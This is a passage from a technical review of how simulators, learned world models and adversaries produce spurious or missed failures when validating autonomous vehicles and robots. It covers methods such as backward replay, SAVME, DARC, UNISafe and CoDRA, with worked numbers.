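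The demonstration is the candidate's sequence of disturbances. Training begins ten steps before the end of the sequence, when the car and the pedestrian are already close to colliding, and the adversary has to produce a failure from there. It may depart from the recorded disturbances, since a small change is sometimes enough to turn a near miss in the finer simulator into a collision. Each time a batch of attempts contains a failure, the starting point moves four steps closer to the beginning of the episode. The starting point also moves back if the adversary finds no failure within a set number of training rounds, but after five such moves in a row, the algorithm rejects the candidate as spurious.

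Koren and colleagues allow five moves because some coarse trajectories don't resemble any fine-grained failure at first, and the adversary needs more training to adapt them. Rejecting a trajectory usually takes little computation, because early attempts start near its end and last only a few steps.

In their standard test, the car starts 55 metres from the crosswalk. The pedestrian starts at the edge of the street, 1.9 metres from the centre of the car's lane, and walks at 1 metre per second. The car follows a simple driving rule that ignores pedestrians on the pavement and brakes hard for one in the road. Two of the case studies changed one property of the simulator each:

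| | Time step | Numerical precision |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse simulator | 10 steps of 0.5 seconds | State values rounded to one decimal place |
| Fine simulator | 50 steps of 0.1 seconds | 32-bit state values |
| Coarse steps used to find a candidate | 25,600 | 57,200 |
| Fine steps to a failure with AST alone | 44,800 | 46,800 |
| Fine steps with backward replay | 19,760 | 13,320 |
| Fine steps with backward replay, starting from the coarse adversary's network | 15,230 | 2,840 |

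For the time-step case, Koren and colleagues repeated each coarse disturbance five times to fill the shorter steps. Backward replay from scratch then needed 44 percent as many fine steps as AST alone. With the coarse steps included, the total was 45,360, slightly more than AST used, so the saving depends on coarse steps needing much less compute. Starting from the coarse adversary's network saved more in both cases, but it found nothing in several situations where training from scratch succeeded.

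These numbers measure how quickly the method finds failures, not how well it rejects spurious ones, because every case study ended with a failure in the finer simulator. Koren and colleagues do not report how many candidates the five-move rule rejected, or whether any of those were genuine failures. They also warn that the finer simulator may contain failures with no close counterpart in the coarse one, which a search guided by coarse failures could miss.

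The method can remove an error only if the finer simulator lacks it. In the precision test, the two versions differed only in rounding, so the check would have missed an error in the equations of motion.

Some failures depend on the choice of simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) asked whether critical scenarios found in either of two industrial driving simulators would recur in the other. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, measured how often failures recurred, using three lane-keeping systems and three simulators. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same system left its lane in two simulators and stayed inside it in the third. The paper calls a failure valid if it recurs across simulators. Of the failures found by searching in a single simulator, 47 percent were valid. Searching in two at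 once and favouring scenarios on which they agreed raised the share to 70 percent.

The other 53 percent are not all spurious. If only one simulator models tyres slipping on a wet bend, a genuine skid will appear in that simulator alone and count as invalid. A spurious failure can also count as valid if all the simulators share the simplification that causes it.

Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, also use results from the finer simulator to improve the search in the coarser one, and finally discard failures whose individual transitions are implausible in the most detailed simulator. They tested the method on a four-by-four grid with puddles, which is too simple to show how it would work for a vehicle.

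### Learning which simulator settings to trust

Detailed simulators are slow partly because they compute things that may not affect the outcome. *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) used a driving simulator with 16 adjustable settings, including the update rate, shadows, camera noise and how many times a laser beam may bounce. The car used a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and braked when it predicted a collision. The settings that mattered were hard to guess in advance, so SAVME learned them while it searched for failures.

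Each training run simulates one scenario twice, once with the recommended settings and once with a combination meant to run faster. The run counts as a success if both simulations agree on whether a failure occurred and the second takes no more than a set fraction of the first's runtime. SAVME tallies successes and losses for every value of every setting. Each tally defines a beta distribution, a curve over possible success rates that narrows as evidence accumulates. After 30 successes and 10 losses, the curve peaks at 0.75. To choose the next combination, the program draws a random number from each value's curve and, for each setting, picks the value with the highest draw. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, mostly picks values that have worked but still tries uncertain ones. A second set of tallies records which scenarios produce failures under the recommended settings.

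SAVME performed best with a runtime limit of 30 percent. After 500 training runs over eight types of scenario, it had reduced the update rate from 10 to 2 per second and the camera's viewing distance from 5,000 to 286 metres. Of the runs it chose after training, 74 percent ended in a failure that also occurred in the detailed simulation. When scenarios were chosen at random and run in the detailed simulation, 17 percent ended in failure. Each SAVME run also took a quarter as long as a detailed one, so SAVME found failures about 18 times faster. With a limit of 20 percent, it was about 8 times faster.

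The tallies treat the settings as independent, which Schlichting and colleagues acknowledge may be too simple. Removing shadows and reducing lidar detail could each be harmless alone but together hide an obstacle. The tallies also count agreement on safe runs as success, which is risky because only 17 percent of randomly chosen scenarios ended in failure. Settings that hid every failure would still agree with the detailed simulation 83 percent of the time. SAVME reduces this risk by steering its runs towards scenarios that fail.

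A coarse simulator that takes little compute may also be reliable in some scenarios but not in others. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran a sample of scenarios in a coarse and a detailed simulator and trained a classifier to predict when their pass-or-fail results would match. During the search, a scenario goes to the coarse simulator only if the classifier is confident of a match. The threshold is cautious because a failure that appears only in the detailed simulator would go unnoticed, whereas one that appears only in the coarse simulator just wastes time. Across three driving scenarios, the method found on average 2.1 times as many failures confirmed by the detailed simulator as a search that used only that simulator, with 31 percent fewer detailed runs. Choosing the simulator at random did not produce the same gains, which suggests that the classifier's predictions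 were useful.

SAVME and SimFusion both treat the detailed simulator as ground truth. They reduce the computation needed to find failures that occur in that simulator, but they would also learn to reproduce its errors.

### Correcting the reward with real transitions

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a correction that uses data from the target system itself. Their method, DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers), trains a policy in a simulator and adds a term to the reward for each transition:

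Δr = log p_real(s′ | s, a) − log p_sim(s′ | s, a)

Here s′ is the next state. The term is zero when the transition is equally likely in reality and in simulation, and negative when it is more likely in simulation. If the policy were an adversary, a would include its disturbance. In a simulator with discrete states where the same state and action always lead to the same next state, p_sim is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The correction then equals the log-probability missing from the AST reward, which was −6.9 in the example.

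Neither probability is known, so DARC estimates their ratio with classifiers that distinguish real transitions from simulated ones. As with the artifacts of synthetic data, the odds from such a classifier equal a ratio of densities, but here recognising the source is the purpose of the training. One classifier receives s, a and s′, and the other receives only s and a. Write L for the logarithm of a classifier's odds that its input is real. Then

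Δr = L(s, a, s′) − L(s, a)

The subtraction removes the effect of differences in how often the real system and the simulator reach a situation. Suppose the classifier given the whole transition assigns a 10 percent chance that it is real, or odds of 1 to 9. If the second classifier, given only s and a, assigns 50 percent, Δr is log(1/9), or −2.2, and the policy loses reward for relying on an unrealistic response. If the second classifier also assigns 10 percent, Δr is zero. In that case, the real system rarely reaches the situation, but the simulator models it correctly. In an experiment with a simulated arm, the method did considerably worse without the second classifier.

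In another experiment with the arm, a policy drifted towards simulator errors without any adversary. One joint worked in the training simulator but was broken in the target. Eysenbach and colleagues trained the policy for 100,000 steps without the correction and recorded what Δr would have been, which fell steadily as the policy learned to use the joint. Once they added the correction, Δr rose and reached zero after about a million steps, meaning the classifiers could no longer tell the policy's simulated transitions from target ones.

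These experiments used a second simulator as the target and trained policies on ordinary tasks, so using DARC to correct an adversary is an extrapolation. The main obstacle is data. DARC periodically runs the current policy in the target system and trains its classifiers on what happens. For an adversary, that would mean staging its disturbances in the real world, for instance by having someone step in front of a car.

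Without real transitions near the failures, the correction is unreliable where the search depends on it. Both classifiers would label a near-collision from the simulator as simulated, because the real data contain nothing like it. The correction would then be the difference between two extreme, poorly determined numbers, and could penalise a genuine failure or leave a spurious one unpenalised. Emergency braking on a test track, at the speeds and distances in the simulated failures, would supply some of the missing evidence. Recordings of crashes may not be needed, since Δr concerns single transitions.

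DARC also cannot add a hazard that the simulator leaves out. Its theory assumes that every transition possible in reality has some chance of occurring in simulation. Eysenbach and colleagues got good results in one task that broke this assumption, where a running robot could hit an obstacle that existed only in the target environment. The policy in that task had to avoid the obstacle, whereas an adversary would have to discover it.

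Later methods handle the mismatch differently. Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* that probability ratios can become infinite or zero when two deterministic systems produce different next states. They compare their approach with PAR, which penalises simulated transitions according to a learned measure of mismatch, and VGDF, which discards simulated transitions whose estimated values look wrong for the target system.

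Their own method trains a value function, so it is closer to training a safety critic than DARC is. It relies on a control variate, a related quantity with a known average that makes an estimate less noisy. If X is a measurement from the real system and Y is the simulator's version of it, the corrected measurement is

Z = X − λ(Y − average of Y)

The bracket averages to zero, so simulator bias of any size does not shift the result. If X and Y tend to rise and fall together, subtracting the bracket cancels some of the noise in X. The weight λ depends on how closely X and Y move together. To get matching values, Hemo and colleagues reset the simulator to each recorded real state and repeat the recorded action.

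The test used a simulated humanoid, with altered gravity in the version that served as the simulator. The method estimated values more accurately than real data alone at every amount of real data tested. Mixing real and simulated data did better with the least real data, but worse with more than about 2,000 real samples.

Rare failures are difficult for this method too. In the simplest use, X would be 1 for a real episode that fails and 0 otherwise. If none of the recorded episodes fails, X never varies, so the estimated λ is zero and the simulator contributes nothing. The estimated failure rate is then also zero, even if the system is dangerous.

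### When the environment makes failure certain

An environment can also produce false failures without an adversary searching for them. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn to use websites, with 500 artificial sites that a language model wrote for purposes such as shopping and banking. The pages looked plausible, but only 48.6 percent of the tasks were possible to complete.

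One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The list page gave the price as $24.99, but the product page gave it as $34.99. The "Add to cart" button changed the page without changing the cart, no link led to the cart, and no button at the checkout could record the order as placed. Every attempt would have counted as a failure by the agent.

Zhang and colleagues assign each failed episode a single cause by running a series of checks in a fixed order:

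1. If no sequence of actions within a length limit completes the task, the cause is an invalid environment.
2. If the site rejected an update to its records, or the records ended up inconsistent, the cause is a faulty state update.
3. If the agent scored above 0.8 for progress but did not finish, the cause is a reward that does not match the task.
4. Otherwise the agent is responsible. It may have used the wrong element on a page, planned badly or run out of time.

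Invalid environments and faulty updates dominated the failures of agents trained on the unrepaired sites. If an agent attempted every task on those sites once and completed half of the feasible ones, impossible tasks would account for 68 percent of its failures. Zhang and colleagues built a program that checks and repairs the sites before training, which raised the feasible share of tasks to 94.8 percent. For the same agent, impossible tasks would then account for about 10 percent of failures.

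The repair program uses its own feasibility check to decide when to stop, which could have inflated that result. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a separate checker, which found 92.9 percent of a held-out sample feasible. They also replayed 240 tasks by hand, and 91.7 percent worked. To compare the effects of different defects, they put individual defects back into repaired sites and retrained the agent. Wrong or malformed content was the most common defect in the original sites but often did little harm. Rarer defects that made a task impossible reduced success the most. On WebShop, an outside shopping benchmark, an agent trained on the unrepaired sites completed 29.6 percent of tasks, compared with 43.8 percent for an agent trained on repaired sites with extra reward for verified progress.

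The order of the checks affects which cause a failure is attributed to. If an agent chooses the wrong product on a site with no working checkout, the procedure attributes the failure to the site, even though the agent also made a mistake. This works for selecting training data because the episode would have failed whichever product the agent chose, so its label doesn't show whether the choice was right.

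The same procedure would be harder to apply to a physical simulator. A program can inspect all of a website's links and records, so it can establish that a checkout button does nothing. But a driving simulator can be internally consistent and still give a tyre too much grip, and finding that error would require measurements from a real road.

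## Failures and safety imagined by learned world models

A world model has no hand-written equations that engineers could check against measurements. Where it has few training recordings, its predictions may differ greatly from what would really happen, and those errors can affect a latent safety filter's critic.

### The parts of a latent safety filter

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes the design that Nakamura and colleagues used for the bag of sweets. An encoder turns each camera image into a latent state z, a list of numbers that summarises the scene. A latent dynamics model predicts the next latent state, z′, from z and an action a. A failure classifier gives each latent state a margin ℓ(z), which is positive for safe states and negative for failures. These three networks learn from real recordings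 in which every image is labelled safe or failed.

The critic V then trains inside the world model, without further contact with the robot. Its targets come from a safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(z) + γ · min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

The minimum makes V track the worst margin along a trajectory, so a robot that falls and gets up still counts as having failed. The maximum assumes the robot takes the safest available action at every step, so a negative value means failure is unavoidable. The safety Q-function of Srinivasan and colleagues instead averages over the actions of one policy. The discount γ keeps training stable, and Seo and colleagues raise it to 0.9999 by the end of training, which leaves almost no weight on the first term. A fallback policy, trained alongside the critic, learns to pick the action with the highest V(z′).

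On the robot, the filter predicts the result z′ of each action the task policy proposes. If V(z′) exceeds a small threshold δ, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. The world model affects the filter twice, by supplying the critic's training targets and by predicting z′ during operation.

### How a dynamics error reaches the critic

In one example from Seo and colleagues, a simulated car has to avoid two regions, but the training images never show it inside one of them. When the world model generates a drive into that region, the car vanishes and reappears somewhere safe.

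Suppose that safe states have a margin of 1, failures have a margin of −1, and γ is 0.9. The car is now so close to the region that no steering can keep it out. One step before entry, the critic's target should be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1), or −0.8. If the world model moves the car to safety instead, the target is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1, or 1, and the error passes unchanged to earlier states:

| Steps before entry | Target with correct dynamics | Target if the car reappears in safety |
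|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.62 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.46 | 1.00 |

The failure classifier does not cause the error, because it never receives a latent state that shows the car inside the region. Longer training does not help, since every target relies on the same wrong prediction. The false escape can even hide a failure that the recordings contain, if an imagined route away from that failure passes through the false escape.

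### Two ways to exploit the model

The maximum in the Bellman equation makes such errors more likely to matter. For example, in a state where all twenty available actions lead to failure, a world model might wrongly predict a safe outcome for each action with a probability of 5 percent. If the errors are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one action looks safe, which is enough to make V positive. The fallback policy then learns to take that action. An optimizer that searches a continuous range of actions has many more chances to find an error.

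An adversary inside the world model reverses the effect. Some filters train against a worst-case disturbance, taking a minimum over disturbances inside the maximum over actions, so the adversary exploits any error that makes a safe action appear to end in failure. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* illustrates this with a car whose steering command may change sign at random. Driving straight past an obstacle is safe because reversing a steering command of zero changes nothing, but an adversary that can alter the latent state freely may still find a prediction in which the car turns into the obstacle. The paper therefore restricts the adversary to a calibrated set of plausible predictions.

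The safety policy's search causes the critic to miss hazards, and the adversary's search causes it to raise false alarms. A critic trained with both can make both errors in different parts of the state space.

### Penalising imagined violations

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) presents an earlier method, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, that uses imagined failures directly. An engineer specifies which states are unsafe, such as a robot lying on the ground, and the agent generates short trajectories with a learned model. If a trajectory reaches an unsafe state, the agent stays there and receives a reward of −C at every later step.

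The penalty has to outweigh anything the agent could gain before the failure. Thomas and colleagues assume that once failure has become unavoidable, it happens within H steps. If rewards range from r_min to r_max, the best policy always chooses safe actions when

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 when H = 10. The threshold rises to 1.73 when H = 100, because discounting shrinks a distant penalty more.

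This result requires the true dynamics, but Thomas and colleagues prove a weaker one for a learned model. The model must output a set of possible next states that always contains the real one, and the critic must use the worst state in that set. The critic then never overestimates an action's value, so any action it rates above a certain level is safe.

The algorithm they tested departs from this proof in two ways. It uses an ensemble of networks trained separately on the same data, whose predictions are not guaranteed to include the real next state. It also averages the training targets over the ensemble instead of taking the worst, because using the worst made the agent too cautious to explore. On four simulated walking and running tasks, the algorithm still matched or exceeded the rewards of methods without a learned model, including that of Srinivasan and colleagues, with a fraction of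 the safety violations.

About 90 percent of the critic's training samples were imagined, but the agent kept collecting real episodes and retraining its models. If it tried an escape that worked only in the learned model, the resulting accident became training data. A latent safety filter trained on a fixed set of recordings doesn't get this correction.

Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, tried to limit the learned model's errors before they caused harm. They derived a bound on how much a policy change could alter the real safety cost beyond what the model predicts. The bound grows with the largest gap between the real and learned transition probabilities. Calculating that gap requires knowing the real dynamics, so they used disagreement among an ensemble of models instead. When disagreement rose, their algorithm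 shortened the imagined trajectories and added more real data. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer training samples than model-free methods, with roughly the same safety costs.

### UNISafe treats uncertainty as failure

UNISafe, the method that Seo and colleagues propose, also uses disagreement in place of error, but makes it part of the definition of failure. Five or ten small networks learn to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each outputs a bell curve with a mean and a spread. The uncertainty score u is

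u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The subtraction removes randomness on which the networks agree, such as sensor noise, and leaves the disagreement that comes from a lack of data.

Suppose two networks predict a single number, and their means differ by 1. If both predict a standard deviation of 2, the curves mostly overlap and u is 0.03. If both predict a standard deviation of 0.25, the curves are nearly separate and u is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. The variance of the means is the same in both cases.

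The score has to depend on the action as well as the state. When the car reappears in a safe place, the predicted latent state looks familiar, and only the transition to it is unfamiliar. In a test where the recordings never entered the failure region, a critic trained with a detector of unfamiliar latent states recognised only 56 percent of unsafe states. A critic trained with UNISafe's score recognised 95 percent of unsafe states and 93 percent of safe ones.

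Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε using conformal prediction, a statistical method that chooses a cutoff from held-out examples. They take a high quantile of the uncertainty scores in each held-out trajectory. With 100 trajectories and a tolerated error rate of 5 percent, ε is the 96th smallest of these quantiles. A new trajectory of the same kind then has at least a 95 percent chance of staying below ε on all but a small share of its steps. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but it gives no assurance that the filter will detect a wrong prediction, because the held-out trajectories contain no unfamiliar transitions.

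UNISafe replaces the failure margin with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the uncertainty exceeds ε. The critic then learns to avoid both, along with any state from which neither is avoidable.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

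| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Did neither | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with plain ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary latent filter, but it overrode five times as many actions. A version trained only on successful runs, which could detect failures only through uncertainty, failed 28 percent of the time. Uncertainty is evidently useful alongside real failure labels but a poor replacement for them. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, UNISafe also prevented more tower collapses than the ordinary filter when the researchers replayed 50 recorded failures.

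In effect, UNISafe creates synthetic failures from gaps in the generator's training data. A gentle movement missing from the recordings gets the same label as a collapse. That may be a sensible precaution on a robot, but the critic then partly learns what was recorded instead of what is dangerous. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite error is also possible, since a transition can look familiar even though the prediction is wrong.

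### When disagreement falls while error grows

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether disagreement tracks error over a long imagined trajectory. They trained Dreamer, the family of world models that UNISafe also uses, on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs for each. They measured uncertainty as the disagreement among an ensemble of five networks. For each run, they chose the ten least and ten most uncertain starting states and generated a 50-step trajectory from each. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the real ones.

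The position error grew whether the predictions started from familiar or unfamiliar states. Uncertainty stayed low throughout the predictions from familiar states, while for unfamiliar ones it began high but soon fell to the same level, although the predictions were still getting worse. Models that work on physical measurements such as joint angles usually become unstable in unfamiliar states, and the disagreement within an ensemble of them rises with the error. The latent trajectories instead drifted toward regions that the training data covered well, where the ensemble's members agreed even though the imagined body no longer matched the real one.

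The drift also made predictions too favourable. Predicted rewards for imagined trajectories were consistently higher than the rewards the same actions earned in the simulator, probably because a trained agent's recordings mostly show good performance. A safety critic could have the same bias if most of its recordings are safe, although Berger and colleagues measured rewards, not failures. Their evidence for the drift comes from two-dimensional projections of the latent space, and they describe it as an observation rather than a definitive finding.

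UNISafe is partly protected against this effect because its Bellman equation tracks the worst margin along a trajectory, so a single step with uncertainty above the threshold counts as a failure even if uncertainty falls afterwards. This catches trajectories that start in conspicuously unfamiliar states, but not the trajectories from familiar states, in which error accumulated without any rise in uncertainty. UNISafe's imagined trajectories last only 20 or 30 steps, which may limit this accumulation but does not rule it out.

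Hansen and Wang (2026) report more hopeful results from a larger study, *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 tasks and found that its errors were concentrated where data were sparse. Three signals predicted these errors, each rising with the actual prediction error across 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. The first is how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much a prediction shifts during the steps that generate it, and the third is how much it varies between random seeds.

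The two results are compatible. Hansen and Wang compared different sequences with one another, while Berger and colleagues tracked uncertainty over time within longer trajectories and used another type of world model. The held-out sequences also came from the training tasks, so the physics had not changed. A signal that detects missing data can work well under those conditions but fail when the world behaves differently than it did in the recordings.

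### A car that moves faster than in training

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Across the mapped positions and headings, the score was not noticeably different inside the zone than outside it. This is probably because every network in the ensemble had learned the old speed, so they all made nearly the same wrong prediction.

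The ACoFi filter also failed. It adjusts its threshold when the critic's value exceeds the target computed one step later. The value and the target both depend on a critic trained in the same faulty world model, and the resulting score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone.

Cao and Bansal propose measuring the error directly. At each step, their filter computes the prediction error e, which is the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new camera image. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius q around the next predicted state, then searches within that radius for the state with the lowest V. If this value is at or below the threshold, the filter overrides the action.

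The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which aims for a chosen rate of misses. A miss is a step on which e exceeds q. The method keeps a working rate α_t, and the radius is the quantile of past errors at level 1 − α_t. After each step,

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss)

where miss is 1 or 0. Cao and Bansal used a target α of 0.2 and a step size λ of 0.05. Each miss therefore lowers the working rate by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. A cap on the radius, set from held-out trajectories, keeps the search from straying into meaningless latent states. Without the cap, the search could exploit the model in the same way as an unrestricted adversary.

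The method has a guarantee, but a loose one. With the settings for a simulated arm, there is at least a 95 percent probability that the share of misses over T steps is no more than

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

The 0.1 allows for the cap, and the 17/T allows for the time the method needs to adapt. The limit is 47 percent over 100 steps and 32 percent over 1,000. It applies to how often the radius is too small, not how often the robot fails. The limit assumes that the new trajectory resembles the calibration trajectories. A sudden change in physics would violate this assumption, and Cao and Bansal note that the filter's own interventions can too.

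In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time. In the arm simulation, the robot had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of them failures. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other methods. They then doubled or halved the model's time step or delayed its camera images. With these changes, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but its uncertainty score, which had been too low for the car, crossed the threshold so often that the arm frequently stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the ordinary latent filter.

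A real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In each of three conditions, the researchers replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 successes under four filters, for 480 runs in total. All four filters rescued many failures under normal conditions. When the arm jerked the dustpan, only UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many. With camera images delayed by ten steps, the best of the older filters rescued half as many as the new one. The replays used fixed sequences of actions, so they did not test whether UNISafe would stall.

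The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but this was still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second. Its main weakness is that it can respond only after it detects an error, so the warning comes too late if the first bad prediction concerns the action that causes the accident.

### What the encoder leaves out

Observed prediction error also depends on the encoder. If the encoder discards information about an obstacle, that information is missing from both the predicted and the inferred latent state, so the distance between them may stay small. Training the critic differently cannot recover the lost information.

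Mootz and colleagues measured the consequences in their maze with a ball and a movable block. They divided the latent states into 100 groups of similar states and the actions into nine groups. Each pairing of a state group with an action group is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. If 80 safe transitions lie in cells without dangerous transitions and 20 lie in cells with some, the overlap is 20 percent. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse those 20 safe transitions to block every recorded dangerous one, so the overlap is the lowest false alarm rate it can achieve while blocking them all.

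The three filters whose refusal rates differed so much had these encoders:

| Encoder | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 96–97% | 0% | 39% |
| World model trained partly on safety labels | 94–96% | 10% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 86% | 72% |

A trained classifier can distinguish between cases within a cell, so the actual filters blocked far fewer safe actions than you would expect from the overlap. The overlap also depends on the number of cells, but the separate encoder had the lowest overlap at every resolution tested.

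The 600 scene pairs are a stricter test. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball and the same action, but the block was in a different place, so the action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The world model trained without safety labels gave both scenes almost identical latent states, even though the block was visible in the images. Its filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116, which produced 484 false alarms and 116 missed hazards. A filter that has to treat both scenes alike makes one error per pair, so changing its threshold cannot reduce the total number of errors.

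An encoder trained only on safety labels keeps whatever information predicts them. In the maze, it kept information about the block, because the labels recorded what happened when the simulator carried out each action. If the failures had come from a generator that left a visible artifact, the same training could have preserved the artifact just as well.

The filter with the separate encoder let the ball reach 72 percent of the reachable goals, as many as with no filter. Wall collisions fell from 37 to 6 percent of episodes, and block collisions from 11 to 1 percent. The other two filters had even fewer wall collisions, but in 61 and 68 percent of the episodes with a reachable goal, the ball neither reached it nor hit anything before time ran out. Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model.

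## Impossible disturbances and unavoidable accidents

An adversary can produce misleading failures even in a perfectly accurate simulator. An adversary controlling another car might brake harder than any tyre allows, swerve into the test car at every opportunity, or pull out so late that nothing could prevent a crash. The simulator would compute each collision correctly, but a critic trained on these collisions could still learn to recognise the adversary's behaviour instead of real hazards.

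### What each defect teaches a critic

An impossible disturbance breaks the laws of physics or exceeds what a machine can do. A car travelling at speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop at a deceleration of a. Two cars that travel at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared each need 25 metres, so the one behind can follow at any distance if its driver reacts instantly. If the adversary lets the leading car brake at 16 instead, that car stops in 12.5 metres, and the follower needs a gap of at least 12.5 metres. A critic trained on the resulting crashes would raise alarms at gaps that are safe.

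An improbable disturbance obeys physics but almost never happens. Suppose one passing car in 100,000 swerves into the test car's path, and half of those swerves end in a collision. The real risk is one collision per 200,000 passing cars. If the adversary makes every car swerve, half of all passes end in a collision, and the critic learns to score a car in the next lane at about 0.5. The critic would then treat every nearby car as unsafe at the threshold of 0.1 that Srinivasan and colleagues used.

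An unavoidable accident is one that no policy could prevent from the current state. The failure label is correct, but every action leads to the same outcome, so the example gives no information about which action is safer. Mei, Nie and colleagues argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) that training a driving policy on such scenarios makes it overly conservative and can cause training to collapse. A critic has a related problem if the generator makes these accidents too common. The recursion carries the failure back to earlier states, so if the adversary can force a crash from any position beside the test car, all of those positions get high values.

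The defects can occur separately, so fixing one may leave the others. For example, a lorry that sheds its load just ahead of a car may cause an unavoidable accident, but this is physically possible and such accidents do happen.

### Limits on the size of a disturbance

The simplest remedy is to cap each disturbance. ISAACS and MAGICS, two methods for adversarial safety training, train a safety critic and a fallback policy against an adversary that must stay within a fixed set of disturbances. In outline, the critic satisfies

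V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of min over d in D of V(s′) }

Here ℓ(s) is the safety margin, d is the disturbance, and D is the allowed set, such as all pushes of up to 50 newtons. MAGICS changes how the networks train against each other so that they converge more reliably, but it keeps the bounded adversary. If the critic is exact, a positive V means the fallback policy stays safe against every sequence of disturbances in D. Engineers who need that assurance may accept the added caution.

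A well-chosen bound excludes impossible disturbances, but the equation contains no probabilities, so it treats improbable disturbances the same as likely ones. Suppose a gust can accelerate a drone sideways by up to 1 metre per second squared and changes every tenth of a second. An adversary that always pushes left at full strength changes the drone's velocity by 5 metres per second in five seconds. If every gust instead pushed at full strength but left or right at random, the typical change would be about 0.7 metres per second, and the chance of fifty pushes to the left in a row would be about one in 10¹⁵.

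A steady wind could also push left for five seconds, so the sequence can be realistic. Its likelihood depends on how one gust relates to the next, which a bound on each step doesn't describe. Tightening the bound doesn't solve the problem, because it also removes single strong gusts that occur in practice.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, limit the adversary's total effort instead. Their method, CoDRA, trains a controller and an adversary on the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared disturbance:

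J = E[ Σ γᵏ c_{k+1} ] / E[ Σ γᵏ ‖w_k‖² ]

The cost c measures how badly the controller is doing at each step, w is the disturbance, and γ is the discount. The controller tries to lower J and the adversary tries to raise it. Write J₁ for the numerator and J₂ for the denominator. Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into ln J₁ − ln J₂, and the adversary then adjusts its policy in the direction

∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂

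A larger disturbance therefore benefits the adversary only if the cost grows by a greater percentage than the squared disturbance. Doubling every push quadruples J₂, so it helps the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. No one has to choose a weight for a separate penalty. The ratio doesn't change the controller's direction of improvement, so the method works entirely by changing the disturbances the controller encounters.

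If the ratio is used exactly as written, the adversary can make J arbitrarily large by making its push ever smaller, because a pendulum that starts slightly tilted has some cost even without a push. In practice, the algorithm adds 1 to its estimates of J₁ and J₂ before dividing by them. A very small push then carries almost no penalty, which removes most of the reward for shrinking it further.

Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on two simulated carts, one balancing a single pole and the other two linked poles. They trained each method 20 times, then removed the adversary and applied a constant sideways force. The comparison methods included RARL, whose adversary had the same force limit but maximised cost alone, and training with random forces. With two poles, the average costs were:

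| Constant force | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

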